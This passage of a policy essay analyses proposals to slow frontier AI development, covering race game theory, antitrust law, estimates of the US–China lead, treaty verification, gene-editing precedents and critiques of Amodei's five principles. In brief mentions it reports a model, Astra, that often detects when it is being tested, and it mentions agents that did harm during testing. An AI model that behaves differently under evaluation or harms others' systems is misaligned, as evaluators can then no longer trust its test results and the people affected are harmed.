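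Adding cuts to capability research improved the 51% by less than one percentage point among the rules Gan tested. This is the strongest result here against slowing development, but it depends on what the company does with its research chips when development is over. If all the chips would go to customers, slowing research makes customers wait for a large improvement. If customers couldn't use them, the delay does less harm and the company should cut capability research too. The company should also cut it when it uses more than about 64% of the company's compute. Gan cites one frontier company's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers.

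These results assume that more compute produces more safety knowledge, with diminishing returns. In both papers, half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated compute. Devoting all of a company's compute to safety, 20 times the usual amount, makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast. If safety research mainly needs time for people to think and observe, a delay may achieve more than adding compute.

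### Wasted time and sudden jumps

A pause can come too early to teach researchers much. Bostrom warns that people might then conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Companies could also spend the time on paperwork that doesn't reduce the real risks. Amodei replies that current models are capable enough to be worth studying.

Gan's scenario partly supports an early pause. In it, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of development, so waiting at the start adds little risk, and what researchers learn during the wait protects all the later models. A later pause could be better if research becomes much more productive as models improve, or if early discoveries don't apply to later models.

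Companies can use a delay to make repairs, as OpenAI did during its 11-day pause. But OpenAI did not measure how much those repairs lowered the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can say whether the benefits of the pause made up for the delay.

Bostrom also fears a sudden jump in AI progress after a pause. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, and companies could use all those improvements at once when it ends. AI might then advance more dangerously than if it had improved steadily, and people would have had no practice with the models in between.

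This is a strong objection to a pause with no limits afterwards, but a regulator can restrict research compute when the pause ends so that models improve at their original speed, as in Gan's policy. Capabilities could still jump if algorithms improved, because the company would need less compute for the same progress. A limit on how much more capable each new model may be would cover gains from both chips and algorithms, as long as evaluators could measure the increase.

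## Why one company or country cannot set the pace alone

A limit on how fast models improve restrains only the developers who obey it. If one company slows down while its rivals carry on, that company falls behind and most of the danger remains.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, can each develop AI slowly or fast. If both go at the same speed, they share the market and earn 4 each. If only one goes fast, it earns 6 and the other earns 2. Each company that goes fast also creates danger that lowers both companies' results by 1. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

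| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A goes fast | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 5 by going fast and 4 by going slowly. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by going slowly. A therefore goes fast whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, although each would have had 4 if both had gone slowly.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls that the philosopher Amanda Askell and her colleagues called this a collective action problem. His example is the 2023 open letter that asked every AI company to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow, though the companies may also have doubted that a pause would achieve anything.

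The result changes if both companies are more afraid of losing control of AI. Suppose both companies' payoffs now fall by 3 when the first one goes fast, but by only 1 more when the second does, because most of the danger is already there.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| A goes fast | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the second table, each company wants to do whatever the other does. If A knows that B has slowed down, A will slow down too, so reliable inspections could be enough to end the race. In the first table, A goes fast even when it is certain that B is slow, so inspections would help only if there were also a penalty for breaking the agreement. Anthropic's position in June resembled the second table, because it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

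A long lead can also change the result. If A is so far ahead that it earns 6 at either speed, going fast only adds danger, and A should slow down alone. But its lead shrinks as it does so. A seven-month lead lasts 14 months if the leader works at half speed and its rival's speed stays the same. American companies are usually much less than seven months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so customers had plenty of alternatives by the time Anthropic announced its delay.

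Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Competition for staff may spread practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress.

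### Investors and the competitor clause

Anthropic has made huge commitments to pay for computing capacity and needs growing revenue to meet them, which makes it harder to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the money behind these commitments as capital that "bets on speed". Anthropic's revenue kept growing during its pause of several weeks, but a year-long pause would be a much harder test of that growth.

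OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards on the protective side.

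The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it may seem, because a second dangerous model adds less danger once a rival has released one, as in the second table. If every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic's policy has had a similar exception since February.

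Such exceptions may sometimes be justified, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. An outside judge would make the clause harder to abuse.

### Competition law

American competition law may forbid the obvious solution, an agreement between AI companies to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, under the "rule of reason". But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, regardless of any justification. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output.

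The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and other companies then stop work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and much higher if the companies formally agree to stop. Separate contracts with a shared auditor who triggers the pauses fall in between. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments and penalties, would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

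Safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. A court might treat a catastrophic risk to the public differently. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophe increase output and favour competition.

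Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already filed a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's September essay, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

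Companies and lawyers have proposed several ways around the problem:

- Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department reopened this service in July 2026, but a month later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987, as Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, point out. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.
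- Regulators could issue guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement covers technical information and does not necessarily protect agreements about the pace of development.
- The government could grant a waiver. Amodei asked for a narrow one covering certain safety discussions, and Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have sought a broad exemption.
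- Congress could require companies to stop at specified thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

Officials distrust the request for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. His suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also save the companies research costs and preserve their lead. If a law set the limit publicly, the companies would have less room to write the limit for their own benefit, although they could still lobby over the law's contents.

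Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and Altman has said OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. But solving the problem in the first table requires a binding commitment about speed, which sharing safety research does not provide.

### How far China is behind

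An American law could slow all the leading American companies at once, but it would not bind Chinese ones. In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that China was about six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

The first estimate rests mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch compares public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models private for months, so ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is about two months longer.

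The second estimate starts from compute. IFP calculated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that China closes about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce, so it is uncertain how much of China's progress comes from compute and how much from copying.

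ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distillation, they can use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data months later at a much lower price. Some may also steal secrets. China's Commerce Ministry calls American accusations about distillation groundless and says many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

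If Chinese companies rely on American progress, an American slowdown would slow them too. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might stay much the same. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would catch up in about seven months at their present pace, or in up to about 13 months if they had to rely on their own work.

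Limits on compute would reduce the United States' lead. On IFP's figures, a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, gives a lead of 13 months, so each doubling adds a little over three. Halving American companies' research compute would eventually shorten the lead by about three months. Cutting it to a tenth, as the AI Futures Project's example of compute floors might, would shorten the lead by almost 11. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions would eliminate a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it. That seems right for moderate limits but doubtful for the strictest ones.

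These estimates also depend on how well American companies prevent copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences work, the American lead should grow. But Chinese companies would then depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

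Others think the gap is smaller. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months and says it narrowed while the United States was tightening its controls on chips. In Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cites a joint American and British assessment that Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model, was about six months behind in hacking ability. If every American company took a six-week delay like Anthropic's and China did not slow down, the delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but around half of a lead of two to three months.

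### The case against slowing first

President Trump called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. His position is strongest if the first country to reach some level of AI gains a military advantage that others cannot undo, because a lead of even a few months could then be decisive. Asia Society doubts that the advantage would last, noting that the United States was the only nuclear power for just four years.

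According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "trailing substantially". He was arguing for keeping the American lead, but the further behind China is, the more safely the United States can slow down for a short time. Amodei shares Trump's fear of a Chinese lead, but would give up some of the American lead for safety.

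China's government also rejected Amodei's proposal. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state-run China Daily called the plan a response to Chinese competition. But China Daily also argued that the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, and Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may go beyond human control.

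They therefore object mostly to the terms. Both tables assume that the rivals are equal and share the market when they slow down together. If China slowed down while the United States kept its lead and its controls on chips, China would be agreeing to stay in second place. It might still accept if it were afraid enough of losing control of AI, but it would probably ask for something in return, such as access to chips.

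### Export controls and talks

American policy on China's access to advanced chips was changing in late 2026. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had been delivered by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. At the start of December, legislators from both parties were trying to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips.

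China can retaliate against American chip export controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and American data centres use many Chinese components, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The controls can lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for safety work, but they also give China a stronger reason to build its own chips, which outsiders would eventually find harder to count.

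After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country may build.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: people should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. None of these principles limits the pace of AI development. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards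 before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Leaders would sign the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A company that finishes a new model every two months would finish about six before then. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait until the summit to act.

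### Checking whether a rival has slowed down

Countries that distrust each other will not slow down on a promise. Inspectors would have several things to check, each with its own gaps:

| What inspectors check | What they could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many a country has bought and where they are | Smuggled chips and chips made at home |
| Data centres | Their size, and how much power they use | What the chips are computing |
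| Work inside data centres | Whether the chips are training models or serving customers | Secret sites and better algorithms |

Some verification work has started for other reasons. To enforce export controls, Nvidia now plans to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology so that it is available if governments decide they need an agreement.

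Hostile countries have accepted close inspection before. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched crews destroy them and made visits at short notice. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory still made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one, so American inspectors X-rayed containers leaving the site.

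Data-centre inspectors would face a similar difficulty, because the same chips can run permitted services or forbidden training. The 1987 treaty was easier to enforce because it banned a whole class of missiles, so a single one found after the deadline proved a violation. A limit on the pace of AI would allow some training, so inspectors would have to measure how much took place.

Missiles are easier to monitor than AI models because they are large, governments own them and nobody can copy them. A thief can copy a model's weights onto a few drives, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips that a secret project needs. Private companies would also have to admit foreign inspectors to buildings full of trade secrets. An AI agreement might need many more parties than the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had only two main parties at first. That treaty still collapsed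 in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied.

Inspectors can miss some violations as long as they catch any secret project before it gives the cheater a decisive advantage. If gaining that advantage would take a year and tens of thousands of chips, occasional inspections might be enough. If AI research became so automated that a few weeks were enough, inspectors would need to monitor data centres continuously.

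### What a national rule can reach

A national vote binds only the companies under that country's laws. An American vote to slow down would apply to most of the leading developers, while a Brazilian vote would apply to hardly any. Brazilians could refuse a risk from their own companies, but they would need an international agreement to refuse one from California or Beijing.

A national safety threshold has a somewhat wider effect, because a country can bar foreign models that fail its tests from its market. That would protect customers from bad products, but it would not stop someone abroad from using such a model to attack the country's hospitals, or prevent people from downloading a model with freely available weights, such as Kimi K3.

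A country has more control over how fast its institutions must adapt. Whatever its rivals do, it can decide how courts accept claims written by AI, or when hospitals may use a new system. Slowing its own developers would help these institutions much less if people could switch to foreign models. A country acting alone to protect its courts should therefore regulate adoption first. But this would not help volunteers who maintain open-source software, because attackers abroad can search their code for flaws with any model they can obtain.

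## Ways to combine safety tests, public consent and institutional capacity

A country that regulates its own AI companies still has to decide what to do when the three rules conflict. Suppose its companies finish three models. The first does AI research by itself and passes every safety test, but 70% of the public objects to AI that builds its own successors. The second writes software and sometimes breaks into other companies' computers, but 70% of the public wants it. The third drafts lawsuits, passes its tests and has public approval, but the courts cannot handle the extra cases.

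| Model | Safety rule | Consent rule | Capacity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher: safe but unpopular | Go ahead | Stop | Go ahead |
| Programmer: unsafe but popular | Stop | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Legal drafter: safe and approved, but courts are unready | Go ahead | Go ahead | Wait |

Assuming institutions could cope with the AI researcher and the programmer, each rule in the table holds back a different model and allows the other two.

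### Vetoes, priorities and divided tasks

The simplest way to combine safety tests, public consent and institutional capacity is to give each a veto, so that a model goes ahead only if it satisfies all three. Nobody then has to weigh safety against consent or capacity, but the combination can block most models even when each requirement alone would let most through. Suppose a typical model has an 80% chance of passing its safety tests, a 60% chance of winning public approval and a 70% chance of arriving when institutions are ready. If these chances are independent, the model has about a 34% chance (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7) of satisfying all three requirements.

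A model's chances of meeting each of the three conditions are unlikely to be independent, since a serious accident could both expose a flaw and turn voters against the model. The share of models that meet all three could be from 10% to 60%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

How long an approval lasts also matters. Suppose a company can apply again every three months, with the same chance of each approval every time. If it needs all three approvals in the same round, it will take three rounds on average. If it can keep each approval it wins, it will take about two. But an old safety approval may no longer be reliable if someone has since written better software around the model.

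Adding vetoes does not make safety tests more accurate, because voters cannot tell when testers have missed a flaw in a model.

Another option is to give one rule priority. If safety comes first, the public can choose only among models that have passed their tests, so no vote can release the programmer. If consent comes first, the programmer is released, and the 30% who did not want it face the danger too. That is a good reason to put safety first, but an absolute priority would give up any benefit, however large, for the slightest reduction in risk. To avoid this, someone with public authority has to decide when a model is safe enough, so safety cannot come entirely before consent.

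A government can instead divide the tasks. A legislature sets the acceptable risk, experts test models against it, and the pace of release depends on institutions' capacity to adapt. The programmer would stay in the laboratory. The company could keep improving the legal drafter but would release it to only a few courts at first. The AI researcher would go ahead if the law allowed such models, and its opponents would have to persuade the legislature to change the law.

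Dividing the tasks among institutions suits their strengths better than giving each one a veto. Legislatures are too slow to judge every model, and testers have no mandate to decide how much danger other people should face. But limiting release does not protect anyone from a model that does harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. For hacking abilities, a requirement that institutions be able to adapt would have to apply before release, for example by giving software maintainers time to repair flaws before a company trains a stronger model.

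### Gene editing after 2015

Scientists have tried to require both safety and public agreement for another technology, human gene editing. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on it in Washington. In its closing statement, the organising committee wrote that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that later generations can inherit.

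The committee did not explain how anyone would measure this consensus, how much agreement would be enough or who would decide that it existed. Over the next eight years, later committees weakened the condition:

- In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions. It wanted the public to keep taking part in the debate but did not require consensus first.
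- In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, having met neither of the 2015 conditions. The organisers of a second summit, in Hong Kong, called his work irresponsible but also called for a "translational pathway" towards acceptable trials.
- In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists tried to restore the condition. They proposed a temporary worldwide moratorium in the journal *Nature*, after which a country could go ahead only if there was broad consensus among its own people.
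- In September 2020, an international commission recommended "extensive societal dialogue" before any country decided whether to allow clinical use.
- In March 2023, the organisers of a third summit, in London, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" because safety standards and systems of governance were not in place. They described public debate as important.

A call for public dialogue had replaced the requirement for public agreement on embryo editing. The safety condition lasted better, partly because laboratories could show that editing caused unwanted genetic changes, whereas nobody had a way to show whether society agreed. There was also a case for relaxing the original wording, since people with different religious views may never agree about editing embryos, and requiring worldwide consensus could amount to a permanent ban. But a call for dialogue alone lets a country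 go ahead with its existing plans whatever the public says.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain gave the public a more definite role when it considered mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a few genes of their own. A mother can pass on faults in those genes that cause severe illness, so doctors replace most of the mitochondria in her egg with healthy ones from another woman's egg. Daughters born this way can pass the change on to their children. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), Britain's fertility regulator, organised the scientific reviews and an early consultation.

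| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | Three scientific reviews | No evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but a need for more experiments |
| 2012–2013 | Public consultation | General support if the treatment was safe enough and well regulated |
| 3 February 2015 | House of Commons vote | 382 to 128 in favour |
| 24 February 2015 | House of Lords vote | 280 to 48 in favour |
| Late 2016 | Fourth scientific review and HFEA decision | Cautious use in selected cases |
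| March 2017 | First licence | One clinic, in Newcastle |
| July 2025 | First detailed results | Eight babies, three of them with low levels of faulty mitochondrial DNA |

This was close to a division of tasks, in which experts assessed the evidence, Parliament decided whether the treatment was acceptable, and the regulator, the HFEA, controlled its spread by licensing each clinic and approving each patient. Parliament voted before the experts had finished, which was safe because the new law allowed the HFEA to license the treatment but did not require it to.

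Britain approved the regulations without a consensus. Most people who responded to a government consultation on the draft in 2014 opposed it, although they had chosen to respond and may not have represented the public. Parliament had the authority to settle the matter, and three quarters of the MPs who voted were in favour. A rule requiring a two-thirds majority for irreversible steps would have given the same result.

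The process took about six years from the first scientific review to the first licence, which is much too long for approving AI models one at a time. Parliament did not have to approve each patient because it had approved the type of treatment. But it could not control what happened in other countries. In 2016, while Congress barred the US regulator from considering such treatments, an American doctor announced that his team had used a related technique in Mexico.

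### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

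These conditions closely resemble those of the gene-editing summit and, like them, don't specify how to tell when they have been met. Pollsters can measure public support, but the signatories did not say how much would count as strong. Nor did they say which scientists would have to agree, or who would announce that the ban was over. If the past is a guide, officials under pressure could declare a loosely worded condition met or quietly replace it with an easier one.

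The public appeal did not need the detail of a law, and its brevity helped people with very different politics sign it. A legislature could make its conditions workable by asking an independent scientific panel for a finding and then requiring a two-thirds vote. It would still have to add a condition on institutions' capacity to adapt. The signatories listed economic obsolescence among their concerns, but superintelligence that scientists trusted and voters wanted could still put people out of work faster than they could find other jobs.

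### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay is more detailed. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) set out his five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
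2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who could work for the government or for licensed private organisations.
4. Companies would observe a waiting period before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
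5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without the required safeguards.

The fifth principle goes further than the second principle's power to block, because it would let the agency act before a model posed an imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. He suggests giving the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would need new legal powers and far more money and staff.

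Under Amodei's proposal, an agency would make decisions based on risk assessments, tests and evaluators, and its main tool would be the power to block. Amodei leaves the standard, "unacceptable risk", undefined. Unless Congress defined it, the agency's staff would decide how much danger people should face.

None of the five principles makes the pace depend on how well courts, schools or employers are coping, so the legal drafter could satisfy all five while the courts fell further behind. The principles leave this out although Amodei worried at length about slow political institutions in his June essay.

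### Critics who want stronger rules

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, objected that the principles would let companies get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that safety thresholds do not guarantee a slower pace, but that is a fault only if the safeguards don't work.

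Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so judging models one by one could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Astra often detects that it is being tested, which supports their worry. Their argument also counts against approval by any other expert body and favours a general limit on capability until the tests improve.

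thezvi worries that a company could satisfy the requirement for risk assessments with paperwork. Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy for its own decisions. In his view, required tests and audits also need consequences. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about embedded evaluators, arguing that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can punish banks. He was answering Amodei's September essay, and the power to block models that Amodei proposed in November partly meets his objection.

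Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. As thezvi points out, he does not explain how he would find that out. The promise also leaves the decision with the company.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, agrees with many of the principles but says Anthropic should be judged on its lobbying. In October, journalists obtained a draft federal bill that the company had written. It would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Anthropic agreed to revise the bill after safety advocates said it would make dangerous models harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

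The draft's main weakness was its requirement, as reported by Common Dreams, that the harm be imminent, which would be hard to prove about a model still in training. The size of the harm was less of a problem, since Anthropic's figures were much stricter than those in OpenAI's framework. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei's essay takes the opposite position on both imminence and state laws. The next bill that Anthropic's lobbyists support will be better evidence of what the company wants than either the draft or the essay.

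### Critics who see protection for established companies

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks Anthropic's rules would burden smaller companies. The October draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Leading models use about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). California's and New York's laws start at 10²⁶. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks also says that a start-up that merely adapted a free model above the limit might have to follow all the rules.

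This is a good objection to the number in the draft, particularly since cheaper computing would bring more companies over a fixed limit every year. It is a weaker objection to the five principles, which Amodei says should apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. Congress could choose a higher number and raise it regularly, but if it raised the number too far, it could miss dangerous models that companies had trained efficiently.

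Other critics question Anthropic's motives. OhmyNews objects that a regulated company is proposing its own standard, and notes that Amodei's essay appeared soon after Google released strong competitors to Claude. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the wish to slow down may be sincere but thinks slowing down would also be strategically useful to the leading companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published the essay. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company, though one morning's trading cannot show whether they expected it to hurt competitors.

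A rule can protect the public and also help the company that proposed it, so the principles shouldn't be rejected just because Anthropic has an interest in them. But given that interest, someone else should write the thresholds and choose the evaluators.

### A supervisor who can stop the work

*Who Can Say No?* offers a way to make outside evaluators less dependent on AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that bank supervisors' pay does not depend on a bank's goodwill, and that supervisors can respond to a problem with increasingly severe measures, up to restricting what the bank does. An embedded evaluator who can only publish a report has none of these advantages.

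Under one proposal, AI companies would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ supervisors whom the companies' chief executives could not dismiss. A supervisor would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. A published list would set out what supervisors could stop, such as a training run above a given size or the release of a model above a given capability.

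Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build and check models, which would show whether evaluators were keeping up. Suppose a company builds a model every two months and its evaluators need three months to review one. After a year the company will have built six models and the evaluators will have reviewed four. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings that carry over into the next model "review debt". Each company would state in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step, and the supervisor would verify that it had finished them.

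This amounts to a capacity rule for evaluators. It could slow development even if no test had found a danger, but it would not make a company wait for courts or schools to adapt. A supervisor might also fail to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but had not used its strongest power by the time the bank collapsed in 2023.

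The proposals can now be compared by their parts:

| Proposal | Measurement | Standard | Decider | Tool | Rule it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Views of scientists and the public | Broad consensus and strong support | Nobody named | Ban on developing superintelligence | Capacity |
| Amodei's principles | Capabilities, risks and safeguards | Thresholds for an agency to set | Government agency | Waiting period and power to block | Capacity; consent only through the passing of the law |
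| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Time to build, time to check and unresolved findings | Completion of checks agreed in advance | Independent supervisor | Power to stop listed actions | Consent; capacity outside evaluation |

OpenAI's November proposal for shared capability limits also omits institutions' capacity to adapt, and does not specify how society would consent. The Sanders–Casar bill partly applies all three rules, because Congress would authorise a pause until a new department could review AI for safety. But the pause would not depend on whether any other institution was ready.

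### Emergency powers, expiry dates and appeals

Dividing tasks carefully takes time, and a model that is already attacking other computers may have to be stopped first. The US government showed it could act quickly in June 2026, when it suspended access to two Anthropic models and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. When officials settle informally, the public has no standard for judging whether the danger has passed. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead.

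An emergency law for AI could specify who may order a stop, what evidence they need, and whether the order covers training, internal use or release. It should also limit how long the order lasts. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations expire after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. American presidents, by contrast, can renew emergency declarations themselves every year, and have kept one concerning Iran in force since 1979. An expiry date restrains an official much more if somebody else decides whether to renew the order, as the elected council did in Cambridge.

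When an emergency stop or a permit expires, the default should avoid the mistake that would be harder to reverse. An emergency stop should lapse unless elected representatives renew it, because otherwise one official could halt an industry indefinitely. Permission for a dangerous activity should also lapse unless renewed, so that the activity stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each AI agent have a named owner and stop on a fixed date unless someone renews its permission.

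Expiry dates are riskier for the safety law itself. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A divided Congress could let an AI law lapse in the same way. A safer law would require a review of its thresholds every year or two and keep the old ones in force until the agency replaced them.

Companies also need a quick way to challenge a mistaken order to block a model. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions, and American aviation law offers an example. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. The suspension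 normally stays in force in the meantime unless the board finds no emergency.

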